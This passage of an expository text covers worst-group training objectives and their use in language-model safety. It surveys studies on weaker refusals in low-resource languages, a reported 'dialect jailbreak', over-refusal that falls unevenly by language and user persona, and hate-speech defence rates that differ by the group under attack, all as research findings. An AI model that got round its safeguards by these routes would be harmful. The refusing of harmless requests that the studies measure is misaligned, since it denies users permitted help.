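Models may be less safe in languages that the usual tests leave out. *LSR* (2026) covers West African languages, including Igbo and Igala, and warns that a model that is 90% safe in English may comply with 45–65% of harmful requests in these languages. Elsewhere, the paper gives the failure rate as 35–55%.

Poor comprehension does not fully explain these failures. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) measured refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately and found that models often answered both in low-resource languages. The models' internal activity still distinguished the two kinds of request, but this did not lead them to refuse the harmful ones.

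Krasnodębska and colleagues also tested whether the choice of training languages matters. They took copies of the two Llama models that no longer refused harmful requests and answered about 60% or more of them, and trained these copies with DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer was always a refusal. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers after this training.

| Training languages | 8B: average | 8B: worst language | 70B: average | 70B: worst language |
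|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve, equally | 3.5 | 9.2 (Slovak) | 0.5 | 1.5 (Slovenian) |
| Six high-resource | 3.2 | 5.7 (Lithuanian) | 2.9 | 11.1 (Slovenian) |
| English only | 2.5 | 6.2 (Latvian) | 5.1 | 19.8 (Slovenian) |
| All except English | 2.1 | 5.3 (Latvian) | 2.0 | 8.3 (Polish) |

The paper concludes that equal representation worked best for both model sizes, but its figures support this only for the 70B model. For the 8B model, equal representation gave the highest average rate and the highest rate in the worst language, even though it used twelve times as much data as English-only training. Giving every group the same amount of data is the simplest alternative to a worst-group objective, and it protected the worst language in one of the two models.

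### The cost of safety training

Speakers of a language can also lose out when safety training makes a model too cautious. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared four open models with altered copies that had lost their tendency to refuse. Each pair answered 300 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, in English and five other languages. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini judged which answer was more helpful. The paper defines a language's safety cost as the altered copy's win rate in that language.

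The average Safety Cost across the five other languages was 19.3 percentage points higher than in English for Google's Gemma 3 and 10.9 points higher for Alibaba's Qwen2.5. It was about the same for Llama 3.3 and 10.3 points lower for Qwen3. The paper's statement that non-English users "consistently bear a higher Safety Cost" therefore fits two of the four models. Among answers of similar length, the differences for Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 shrank to 13.3 and 8.0 points. On ordinary requests that do not sound dangerous, they were 6.2 and −0.1 points.

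On the hardest of the three sets of requests, much of the loss in helpfulness came from refusals. Gemma 3 refused 22% of these harmless requests in English, 46% in Arabic and 53% in Vietnamese. On the other two sets, refusals explained little of the loss. The safety-trained models usually answered but gave less practical detail, which a count of refusals would not measure.

The figures are better for comparing languages than for showing a net loss. In English, the altered copy of Gemma 3 won only 17.5% of the time, so the judge usually preferred the safety-trained version. Yoon and colleagues also describe a "double penalty" for many languages, whose users get both weaker protection and less helpful answers. For Gemma 3, though, protection differed little between languages. Safety training reduced unsafe answers by 78 points in English and by 76 to 79 points in the other languages.

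### What users disclose about themselves

Some studies keep the language the same and vary the description of the user. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put short biographies in front of 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11% of the questions when the biography described a foreigner with little education and weak English, compared with 3.6% with no biography. In many cases it answered the same question correctly for other users. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused no more often than usual, but all three models gave fewer correct answers on misconceptions to less educated users and to non-native speakers. Accuracy dropped most for users who were in both groups, so a developer who grouped users by education alone, or by English alone, would average the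 worst results with better ones.

All three models are more than two years old, and the biographies were partly caricatures. A newer study, *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), asked two open models, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, to complete sentences on gender, race, religion and politics. Qwen3 never refused. Gemma 3 failed to complete the sentence 7.5 percentage points more often when the user said "I'm Black Male" than when the user said "I'm White Male". Only 38 of Gemma 3's 1,743 failures were explicit refusals. Most of the others were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. Users who said "I'm Black Male" got worse service, but the results are only weak evidence that safety training caused the difference.

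Haq and Saldías also report a "dialect jailbreak", in which writing in dialect brought refusals close to zero, but the prompts in dialect contained no personal introduction. There were 95 evasions for prompts in standard English without an introduction, 116 for those in African American English, and 630 for those in which the user said he was Black. The introduction therefore seems to matter much more than the dialect.

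Such differences vary greatly between models. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that false refusals averaged 14.68% when prompts carried a sociodemographic persona. With the persona "black", some models never refused and others refused 40% of the time.

A model can also put a group at risk by treating everyone the same. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected advice on health and money from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's o3 model then rated the advice for safety, with and without a profile of the recipient. Without a profile, the advice scored about 5 out of 7, or "safe". For people with several compounding problems, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness, the same advice scored 3, or "somewhat unsafe". Including as many as five facts about the user in the prompt did not fully close the gap. The researchers did not check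 o3's ratings against human experts, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, advice that suits most people could plausibly be dangerous for a few, and a measure of harm based only on the text cannot detect this.

### The people whom harmful text attacks

A model can harm people who don't use it. If a chatbot writes abuse aimed at disabled people on request, the user gets what they wanted and others suffer. In *Safety Is Not Universal*, Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on such requests using MiJaBench, a benchmark of 43,961 adversarial prompts in English and Portuguese. The prompts seek hateful text about 16 minority groups, with about 2,000 prompts per group in each language. The researchers measured the defence rate, which is the share of prompts that did not lead to harmful text. Within a single model, this rate differed by up to 42% depending on the group under attack.

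In English, the average defence rate was 12.3 percentage points above the mean for attacks on Black people and 4.9 points above it for attacks on Muslims. It was below the mean for attacks on Native Americans (by 2.1 points), women (3.4) and disabled people (8.1). In Portuguese, the order was similar, but the differences were at most about half as large, and the rate for attacks on women was slightly above the mean.

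These results are not evidence about disabled people's own conversations with a chatbot. To protect disabled people from abuse, a developer has to group the examples by the people they attack rather than by who typed the request. Giving more weight to disabled users' phones would not help, because the abusive requests mostly come from other people's phones.

The study also shows why improving the worst group's result and narrowing the gap between groups are different goals. From the smallest to the largest Qwen3 model that Brito and colleagues tested, the average defence rate rose from 2% to 16%, and the standard deviation across groups rose from 0.004 to 0.062. They see this wider spread as a loss of fairness. But even for people with mental disabilities, the larger model stopped 7% of attacks, more than the smaller model's 2% average. The larger model is therefore better by the worst-group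 objective, but a developer who minimised the gap would choose the smaller one.

Brito and colleagues then tried to repair the problem in a one-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained it with DPO to prefer refusals written by Google's Gemini over its own harmful answers. They left out every example about Native Americans, yet the defence rate for attacks on that group rose from 32% to 73%. In another run they left out one method of attack, and the defence rate against it rose from 6% to 39%. Protection can therefore spread to groups that are missing from the safety data. But the benchmark contains no harmless prompts, so the results can't show whether the model learned to recognise hatred in general or only to refuse more often.

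*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured harmful compliance and over-refusal in 21 open models, and concludes that models protect disabled people less well than racial and religious groups. Its detailed figures clearly support this only for Airavata, an Indian model, which produced harmful text for 9.0% of prompts about mental disability and 2.6% to 5.7% of prompts about other groups. DeepSeek-R1-7B had its highest rate on prompts about Jews and one of its lowest on prompts about mental disability. A developer therefore has to measure their own model instead of taking the worst-off group from a published study.

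A group can also suffer both kinds of failure. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jews, compared with 8.6% of harmless prompts overall. Its rate of harmful compliance on prompts about Jews was also among its highest, though only 0.19%.

### Small groups and badly served groups

Being small is only one cause of a high loss. A small group does well if its needs resemble the majority's, because the model learns them from the majority's data. Even a large group does badly if its task is hard or developers have neglected it. For example, women are about half of the population, but the models in Brito and colleagues' study protected them less well in English than average, and less well than Native Americans.

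The worst-group objective focuses on the group with the highest loss, regardless of its size. Suppose that three groups make up 90%, 9% and 1% of a chatbot's users, and that 1%, 12% and 6% of their conversations go wrong, respectively. The objective focuses on the second group because it has the highest failure rate. The smallest group's rate could double to 12% without changing the maximum. A developer who also wants to help the smallest group can give every group a minimum weight or use a softer objective such as q-FFL.

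The result also depends on how finely the developer divides the users. Splitting a group never lowers the highest group loss, because a group's mean lies between the means of its parts. Finer groups reveal more failures, as the Latvian case shows, but each has fewer examples, so its guarantee is weaker. Some divisions are also impractical because the data is missing. Software can usually identify a user's language from the text, but few datasets record whether someone is isolated, in debt or seriously ill. Kempermann and colleagues' results suggest that these users may be among those who most need protection.

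### A loss that refusing everyone cannot satisfy

The next-token loss is the easiest measure to use, because it is available for every training text and gradient descent can lower it directly. However, it measures how well a model predicts text rather than how harmful its outputs are, so a model with a low loss on abusive posts is good at predicting abuse, and therefore at writing it.

A preference loss comes closer to measuring safety if annotators mark the safer answer as the better one, but how close depends on what the pairs contain. In RefusEU's training data, every preferred answer is a refusal, so a model can lower its loss by favouring refusals of any kind. Human raters can also introduce errors. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that raters who know little about a subject reward answers that confirm what they already believe, which would teach a model to mislead less educated users.

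A developer can also measure harm itself by having a person or another model judge whether each answer is harmful. Gradient descent cannot work directly on these yes-or-no judgments, but the developer can use them as rewards in reinforcement learning, or use them only to set the group weights while training the parameters on an ordinary loss.

Measured rates of harmful compliance depend heavily on the judge. Al Hasan and Biswas had two models judge every answer. The two judges' results had a correlation of 0.99 for over-refusal rates, but only 0.36 for harmful compliance rates. On a set of hateful prompts, one judge put Llama 3.1 8B's rate of harmful compliance at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. Judges that disagree this much about a model may also disagree about which group is worst off, and the objective would then move weight to different users depending on the judge.

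Let $H_k$ be the share of harmful requests from group $k$ that the model complies with, and let $R_k$ be the share of the group's harmless requests that it refuses. A model that refuses every request has $H_k=0$ for every group, and one that refuses none has $R_k=0$ for every group. Either rate alone can therefore be minimized by a useless model, whether the objective uses the average across groups or the worst group.

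A combined loss can count both failures:

$$\ell_k=\frac{c\,H_k+R_k}{c+1}$$

Here $c$ is the weight of a point of harmful compliance relative to a point of over-refusal. The table applies this formula to some of Al Hasan and Biswas's overall results on OR-Bench, a set of mostly harmless requests that sound dangerous. It also includes two hypothetical models, one that refuses everything and one that complies with everything. All figures are percentages.

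| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance | Combined, $c=1$ | Combined, $c=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7 | 11.7 | 26.2 | 14.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3 | 29.7 | 15.0 | 27.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1 | 0.3 | 5.7 | 1.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Refuses everything | 100 | 0 | 50.0 | 9.1 |
| Complies with everything | 0 | 100 | 50.0 | 90.9 |

With equal weights, DeepSeek's model does better than Airavata, but Airavata does better once $c$ exceeds about 2.2. At $c=10$, the model that refuses everything beats both, so a very high weight on harm partly brings back the useless solution. The choice of $c$ should also reflect that real users make far more harmless requests than harmful ones.

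Across the 21 models, over-refusal and harmful compliance had a correlation of −0.03, so models that refused more harmless requests were not reliably safer. The models were trained differently, so this result does not mean that a developer can make one model more likely to refuse without also blocking more harmless requests.

Alternatively, the developer can minimise the largest $H_k$ while keeping $R_k$ below a fixed limit. The limit has to apply to each group separately, because refusing every harmless request from a group that makes 1% of such requests would raise the average by at most one percentage point.

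### Excess loss

Losses are difficult to compare when one group's task is harder than another's. In the earlier two-client example, average training leaves client 2, whose answers are coin tosses, with the higher loss. But 0.693 of client 2's loss is unavoidable, while all of client 1's loss is avoidable. The avoidable loss is 0.288 for client 1 and 0.144 for client 2, so client 1 is worse off by this measure.

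Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, proposed to minimise the largest avoidable loss, which they call regret and others call excess loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_k\;\Big[L_k(\theta)-\min_{\theta'}L_k(\theta')\Big]$$

The term after the minus sign is the lowest loss that any model of the chosen type could reach for group $k$ if it served only that group. In the example, $u$ is the probability that the model gives to the answer 1, and the solution is the value of $u$ at which both clients have the same excess loss.

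| Objective | $u$ | Client 1: loss | Client 1: excess | Client 2: loss | Client 2: excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average training | 0.75 | 0.288 | 0.288 | 0.837 | 0.144 |
| Largest raw loss | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Largest excess loss | 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0.916 | 0.223 |

Compared with the average model, the raw objective helps client 2 but harms client 1, and the excess objective does the reverse.

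Excess loss can also lead to a poor choice, as Agarwal and Zhang show with an example. Suppose that the best available losses are 0 for group 1 and 0.4 for group 2, but no single model reaches both. One candidate model has losses of 0.5 and 0.9, so its excess is 0.5 for each group. Another has losses of 0.51 and 0.4, so its excesses are 0.51 and 0. Minimizing the largest excess selects the first candidate, even though its loss is only 0.01 lower for group 1 and is 0.5 higher for group 2. Minimizing the largest raw loss selects the second candidate, which almost anyone would prefer.

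In practice nobody knows the lowest possible loss, so developers estimate it. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) describes the usual method, which is to train a reference model on each group's data alone and subtract its loss from the shared model's. This is least reliable for small groups, because a reference model trained on a few hundred examples may do worse on new data than the shared model. The group's excess loss is then negative, and the objective treats the group as well served even if a better reference would have shown large avoidable errors. Agarwal and Zhang's guarantee also weakens for small groups. Its error term is proportional to $B/\sqrt n$, where $B$ is the largest factor by which the method may have to scale up an example's weight. For a group with 1% of the data, $B$ is 100.

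Developers also have to decide what loss counts as unavoidable. Agarwal and Zhang subtract the lowest loss within the chosen family of models. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) refers instead to the Bayes risk, the lowest loss that any predictor could reach. The two differ when no model in the family suits a group well. If a language model breaks Latvian words into too many tokens, a reference model with the same design has the same problem, and subtracting its loss hides the problem.

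The correction changes nothing if the measure is harmful compliance alone. A model that refuses everything has a rate of zero in every group, so the entire rate is avoidable and the excess equals the raw rate. The correction does matter for next-token losses, because some texts are less predictable than others, and for losses that combine harmful compliance with over-refusal, because some groups' requests are more ambiguous.

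### Rawls and Harsanyi

Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their position in it. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he argued that they would judge arrangements by the position of the worst-off, because they could not estimate their chances and might otherwise end up with a life they could not accept. The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar thought experiment in the 1950s to argue that someone with an equal chance of being anybody would choose the highest average welfare. In 1975 he objected that absolute priority for the worst-off gives absurd results. It would give a scarce drug to a patient with terminal cancer, who would gain a few months, instead of an otherwise healthy patient whose life it would save. Rawls had meant his principle for a society's basic institutions, not for single decisions like this. A chatbot's developer often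 knows roughly how large the groups are, which weakens the argument from unknown chances. But some harms, such as a suicide, cannot be undone, which supports the argument from unacceptable outcomes. Harsanyi's approach can allow for such harms by counting them as far worse than a wrong answer in a quiz, but it does not give a user's harm extra weight merely because the user belongs to the worst-served group.

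## Training large networks on the worst known group

The worst-group objective may not help a large neural network, even when the developer has a list of groups, a measure of harm and a group label on every training example. Such a network can fit every training example, and the convergence guarantees do not cover its non-convex loss.

### The weight update

Group DRO, as Sagawa and colleagues implemented it, is a game between parameters and group weights, like Stochastic-AFL, except that the weights change by multiplication. At each step, the weight of group $g$ becomes

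$$q_g\;\leftarrow\;\frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_j q_j\,e^{\eta L_j}}$$

where $L_g$ is the group's loss on the current batch of examples and $\eta$ is a step size. The parameters then move downhill on the loss weighted by $q$. Suppose that two groups start with equal weights, $\eta$ is 0.1, and their losses stay at 0.2 and 0.8. After 100 steps, the second group's weight is $e^6\approx 403$ times the first's, or 99.8% of the total. The update adds less than 5% to the running time.

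For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues proved that the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$. Convexity also guarantees that there is some fixed set of weights for which minimising the weighted average gives the worst-group solution. They showed that a non-convex problem may have no such weights, using a counterexample with one parameter and two data points. The worst-group solution has a maximum loss of 0.6, but minimising any weighted average of the two losses leaves one of them at 1.0.

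Theoretical progress on this problem has been modest. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) proves a guarantee for a single-neuron network and leaves the pretraining of language models to future work.

### When every group's loss is near zero

Suppose the network in the example above has fitted its training data, so that the two losses are 0.001 and 0.004. The second group's loss is still four times as high, but after 100 steps its weight is only 50.7%. The objective now weights the groups almost equally, even though the network may do much worse on new data from one of them.

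Sagawa and colleagues studied this on three datasets in which a shortcut works for most examples. Waterbirds consists of photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. In MultiNLI, the network must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in the contradictions. The smallest group is the 1,521 pairs, out of 206,175, in which the second sentence contains such a word but still follows from the first. CelebA is the set of celebrity photographs with few blond men. The researchers used ResNet50, a standard image network, for the photographs and BERT, an early language model, for the sentences.

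The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new data.

| Dataset and training | Worst group: average training | Worst group: group DRO | Overall: average training | Overall: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, usual settings | 60.0 | 76.9 | 97.3 | 97.4 |
| CelebA, usual settings | 41.1 | 41.1 | 94.8 | 94.7 |
| MultiNLI, usual settings | 65.7 | 66.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 95.7 | 96.6 |
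| CelebA, strong penalty | 37.8 | 86.7 | 95.8 | 93.5 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 93.8 | 93.2 |
| CelebA, early stopping | 25.0 | 88.3 | 94.6 | 91.8 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 66.0 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 81.4 |

With the usual settings, both methods fitted at least 99% of the training examples even in the worst group, and group DRO barely helped on CelebA or MultiNLI. The paper describes Waterbirds the same way, but group DRO raised worst-group accuracy there by 17 points.

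The remedy was to stop the networks from fitting every training example. One way is to regularise them by penalising large parameter values. The researchers made this penalty 1,000 times its usual strength for CelebA and 10,000 times for Waterbirds. Another way is to end training early. With either change, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to about 85% or more on both image datasets. On MultiNLI, early stopping helped but a stronger penalty did not.

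The same changes made average training much worse for the smallest groups. On Waterbirds, early stopping cut its worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 6.7%. When a network cannot fit every example, average training leaves the errors in the group that counts least toward the average. Developers often fine-tune language models for only a few passes over the data, so fine-tuning may already be a setting where the choice of objective matters most.

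Even with regularisation, accuracy dropped more between training data and new data for some groups than for others. In the Waterbirds model with a strong penalty, it fell by 15.4 points for the smallest group and by 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's number of training examples and $C$ is a tunable constant. This term is larger for small groups, so training focuses more on them before their errors on new data appear. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while overall accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. When $C$ was too large, small groups improved at the expense of large ones.

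These results all measure accuracy on groups defined by the correct label together with a background or gender. They show that group DRO can stop a model from relying on a known shortcut. But a model may do badly on a group of users without relying on a shortcut, for example because it was trained on too little text in their language.

### When weights change the final network

Sagawa and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Byrd and Lipton that weighting the examples had little effect on neural networks without regularisation. The formula for the loss helps explain why. When there are two possible answers, the cross-entropy loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ is the amount by which the score of the right answer exceeds that of the wrong one. For large margins this is close to $e^{-m}$. Multiplying it by a weight $w$ gives

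$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\ln w)}$$

so the weighted example has the same loss as an unweighted one whose margin is smaller by $\ln w$. A weight of 100 shifts the margin by 4.6. That matters a great deal when margins are around 5 and very little when they are around 500. A network that can classify every training example correctly can keep lowering its loss by increasing its margins, so a fixed weight gradually loses its influence. If the network cannot fit everyone, the weights continue to determine which errors remain.

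Language-model pretraining is mostly in the second situation. Many words can follow a passage, so even a perfect model has a next-token loss above zero, and a model that reads each text once has little chance to memorise it. The weights then affect how the model divides its limited capacity and training time between groups.

Scarce text is an exception, because developers repeat it. *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (Held, Paranjape and colleagues, 2025) uses a collection of 2.1 trillion tokens, of which 3.7 billion come from Wikipedia. If Wikipedia made up 7% of a 1.6-trillion-token training run, the model would train on it about 30 times. Text in a small language could need as many repetitions to reach the same share, and the model might then memorise part of it. Fine-tuning also tends to repeat small datasets, so the zero-loss problem can return there even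 if it was absent from pretraining.

### Protecting the worst topic

Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, applied the objective to next-word prediction before group DRO took its present form. They kept a fixed set of 500,000 sentences from Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses and added varying amounts of news. A model trained on the reviews alone had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews. When news made up 90% of the training text, perplexity on new reviews rose to 43, although the model had trained on the same review sentences.

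Their method first uses an algorithm to sort the sentences into ten topics by finding words that tend to occur together. It then trains on the topics with the highest losses, with a limit on each topic's weight. If the developer wants to protect any mixture of topics that covers at least a fifth of the data, no topic's weight may exceed five times its share of the data. A topic with 10% of the sentences and the highest loss would then receive half of the total weight, and the next-worst topics would share the rest.

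This lowered the perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points, about half the increase that the news had caused. Perplexity also fell by about 4 points on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training data.

Two design choices were essential. The first was to protect topics. When the researchers protected arbitrary sets of sentences instead, perplexity exceeded 80, because the hardest sentences were often garbled ones that the model should not imitate. The second was to use excess loss, which is the model's loss minus that of a simple model that looks only at pairs of adjacent words. With raw loss, the method concentrated on news, which is harder to predict, and did less for reviews.

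In the paper's examples, the new model was better at predicting typical remarks about food and service, but worse on a review that described an accident and a rescue. These are only a few selected sentences, but they suggest that protecting a topic has a limit, since a model can improve on the group as a whole and still get worse on an unusual subject within it.

### DoReMi

Four years later, Xie, Pham and colleagues at Google (2023) used the worst-group objective in *DoReMi* to choose the training data for a model with eight billion parameters. Their groups were the 22 sources of the Pile, a collection of text that includes web pages, Wikipedia and scientific papers. The procedure has three steps.

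1. Train a reference model with 280 million parameters on the usual mix of sources.
2. Train a second model of the same size, the proxy, with group DRO on excess loss relative to the reference. Record the weights of the sources at every step and average them.
3. Discard the proxy and train the large model in the ordinary way on data sampled according to the average weights.

The first two steps used 8% as much computation as the third. The large model took 75,000 steps to reach the accuracy that a model trained on the usual mix reached in 200,000, and it finished 6.5 percentage points ahead on five tests, mostly of question answering. Perplexity fell on all 22 sources, and on the worst one it fell from 5.5 to 4.3. Although the share of scientific papers from arXiv fell from 10.5% to 0.4%, the model still became better at predicting them. Xie and colleagues suggest that very easy and very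 unpredictable sources need few examples, while the model learns patterns from text of medium difficulty that are useful elsewhere.

Only the proxies, not the large model, were trained on the worst-group objective, and their results were less encouraging. The 280-million-parameter proxy beat average training on 19 of the 22 sources, but a one-billion-parameter proxy did worse than average training on all 22. The larger proxy's log-perplexity on the worst source was 2.11, compared with 1.94 for average training and 1.92 for a model of the same size trained on data sampled with the proxy's weights.

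Xie and colleagues suspect that sampling more examples from a source works better than multiplying its loss by a weight, as the proxy did. If so, a developer who wants to protect a group in a large model should change how often the group's examples appear in training. But the main result of *DoReMi* is evidence for a way of choosing data and doesn't show that direct worst-group training works at scale.

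### Later tests of DoReMi

In *DataFlex*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and seven sources of text. The table gives log perplexity (lower is better) after training on 6 billion and 30 billion tokens.

| Source (share of the data) | 6B: natural mix | 6B: DoReMi | 30B: natural mix | 30B: DoReMi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (54.1%) | 4.278 | 4.108 | 3.723 | 3.731 |
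| C4 web text (28.7%) | 4.532 | 4.358 | 3.505 | 3.503 |
| GitHub (4.2%) | 2.640 | 3.420 | 3.163 | 2.973 |
| Books (3.7%) | 4.778 | 4.661 | 5.329 | 5.214 |
| arXiv (3.4%) | 3.508 | 3.413 | 4.540 | 4.441 |
| Wikipedia (3.1%) | 3.546 | 3.997 | 3.215 | 2.985 |
| StackExchange (2.8%) | 3.402 | 3.788 | 2.850 | 2.706 |

In the shorter run, DoReMi helped the two largest sources and hurt three of the five small ones. Perplexity on computer code from GitHub rose from 14 to 31. In the longer run, every source except Common Crawl improved. Books, which had the highest raw loss, improved in both runs. The runs are hard to compare, because with the natural mix three sources were harder to predict in the longer run, despite five times as much training.

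Liang and colleagues also report gains of about half a point on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. These gains mean little, because all the models scored between 25% and 26% and random guessing would score 25%. Online data mixing, a rival method, adjusts the shares during the main run instead of fixing them in advance. It did better than DoReMi on books, the source with the highest loss, with lower perplexity in both runs.

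DoReMi has mostly performed worse than simpler rules in comparisons. In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of sources. Compared with taking equal amounts from each source, DoReMi lowered average perplexity by 0.2 to 0.4 points in three cases and raised it by 0.7, 5.3 and 6.9 points in the other three. The researchers attribute such failures partly to DoReMi's weight update, which assumes that more text from one source improves predictions only for that source. DoReMi therefore does not measure how much a small group gains from the majority's data.

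Held and colleagues compared nine existing ways of mixing data for models with 550 million to 4.1 billion parameters. UniMax did best. It spreads training as evenly as possible over the sources but limits how often any source repeats. It beat three versions of DoReMi with both plentiful and scarce data, and it needs no extra training runs. In *RegMix* (2024), DoReMi's weights beat the Pile's original mix on five of nine benchmarks, and training on web text alone beat that mix on six.

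These studies judged models by average perplexity or average performance on capability tests. A method could score worse than others on both averages and still perform best on the worst source. None of the studies measured harm to users.

A small run can give misleading weights for a large one. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) points out that a short experiment repeats scarce, high-quality text less often than the full run does, which shifts the mix that appears to be best. This distortion grows with model size. Groups with little data are therefore the most likely to receive the wrong weight.

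Researchers have since applied group DRO to other stages of language-model training, though seldom with groups of users. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups problems by difficulty. *RobustDebias* (2026) comes closer to user groups, grouping sentences by whether they contain, for example, gendered or religious terms. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026), on training one model to imitate several others, warns that outliers can dominate the worst case. It cites DORO, a method that discards some of the highest-loss examples. This protects against corrupted data but could also discard real examples from a badly served group.

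### Balanced sampling and the last layer

The easiest way to use group labels is to sample every group equally often, because the weights are fixed and there is no game to solve. Retraining the last layer takes slightly more work. The developer trains a network on the average loss, freezes everything except the final layer, and refits that layer on a small dataset with equal numbers from each group. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). The table's other figures come from Sagawa and colleagues, who tuned all three of their methods more thoroughly than in the earlier comparison. All figures are percentages of correct answers in the worst group.

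| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average training | 63.7 | 47.8 | 66.4 |
| Balanced sampling | 88.0 | 83.3 | 64.8 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 |
| Last-layer retraining | about 93 | about 88 | about 75 |

Balanced sampling gave most of the benefit on the two image datasets but none on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues found that it overemphasised the rare group in MultiNLI, so the network fitted that group's training examples very closely and did worse on other groups. Equal weights suit groups that are equally hard to learn, whereas group DRO shifts weight to whichever group currently has the highest loss.

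Last-layer retraining came close to group DRO on all three datasets, though small differences between separate experiments are unreliable. This suggests that the frozen layers already contained enough information to recognise a waterbird on land, and that the final layer had relied too much on the background. Some safety failures may be similar. In low-resource languages, for example, models' internal activity still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. A small adjustment using balanced data might then be enough to fix such failures, but the image results do not establish this for refusals, which require generating text rather than choosing between two labels.

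Both alternatives still need group labels. Last-layer retraining can also use only features the network already has, so it would help little with a language the model has barely learned.

### How many examples each group needs

Training only the last layer with cross-entropy is a convex problem, so the theoretical guarantees apply again. Let $m$ now be the number of groups and $\varepsilon$ the permitted gap between the largest group loss and its lowest achievable value. Sagawa and colleagues' bound implies on the order of $m^2\log m/\varepsilon^2$ steps. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries* (Bai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee for its own algorithm with about $m\log m/\varepsilon^2$ examples. Every method needs at least on the order of $m/\varepsilon^2$ examples, so a better algorithm could improve this order by at most the factor $\log m$.

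Their algorithm chooses which groups to query for fresh examples. The number of queries can vary by round, for instance with the number of human reviewers available. In each round, the algorithm picks one group at random with probabilities equal to the current weights, then picks any others uniformly from the remaining groups. The weighted choice favors groups with high losses, while the uniform choices reveal whether another group has become worse.

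Bai, Yu and colleagues tested their method on CivilComments, a dataset for training moderation software to recognise toxic comments, on which accuracy is known to differ between groups. *Just Train Twice*, by Liu, Chen and colleagues, cites a classifier with 92.6% accuracy overall but only 69.2% on non-toxic comments that mention Black people, so it wrongly flagged almost a third of them. Bai, Yu and colleagues froze a small language model and trained a final layer with 16 groups. To bring the largest group loss down to 0.64, their method needed about 102,000 examples and 7 seconds, compared with 120,000 examples and 79 seconds for a method that queries one group per round. A classifier that gave every comment a 50% chance of being toxic would have a loss of 0.693, so the experiment shows that the algorithm is fast but doesn't show that it produced a good moderator for the worst group.

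Choosing which groups to sample during training can also reduce the amount of data needed. *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes* (2023) notes that a dataset collected in advance needs on the order of $dm/\varepsilon^2$ examples, where $m$ is the number of groups and $d$ measures how many different patterns the family of models can fit. Adaptive sampling reduces this to roughly $(d+m)/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. If $d$ is 1,000 and $m$ is 100, $dm$ is 100,000 and $d+m$ is 1,100. Adaptive sampling needs fewer examples because the groups share one model, so examples from one group can help rule out models that are bad for several.

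The saving may be larger still if only a few groups are ever close to being the worst. *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) gives a bound whose largest term depends on the number of such groups rather than the total number. With five such groups among 100, that term shrinks by a factor of about 20, though the method first has to sample every group to find them.

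Adaptive sampling requires going back for more data, and *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (2025) finds that the fewer times a learner can do this, the more examples it needs in total. A developer can commission another batch of test requests in Latvian whenever Latvian has the highest loss. But new conversations with people in a manic episode are much harder to obtain, and for such a group the developer may be limited to the examples already collected.

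## Worst-group objectives in preference and safety tuning

Language models learn much of their safe behaviour in preference tuning, so it is a natural stage to apply a worst-group objective. Researchers have done this since 2024, mostly using survey opinions or simulated tastes as the groups' preferences.

### Group-robust DPO

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, started from the reward model that RLHF fits to people's comparisons. Its usual loss is an average over all comparisons. They replaced this with the loss of the worst group:

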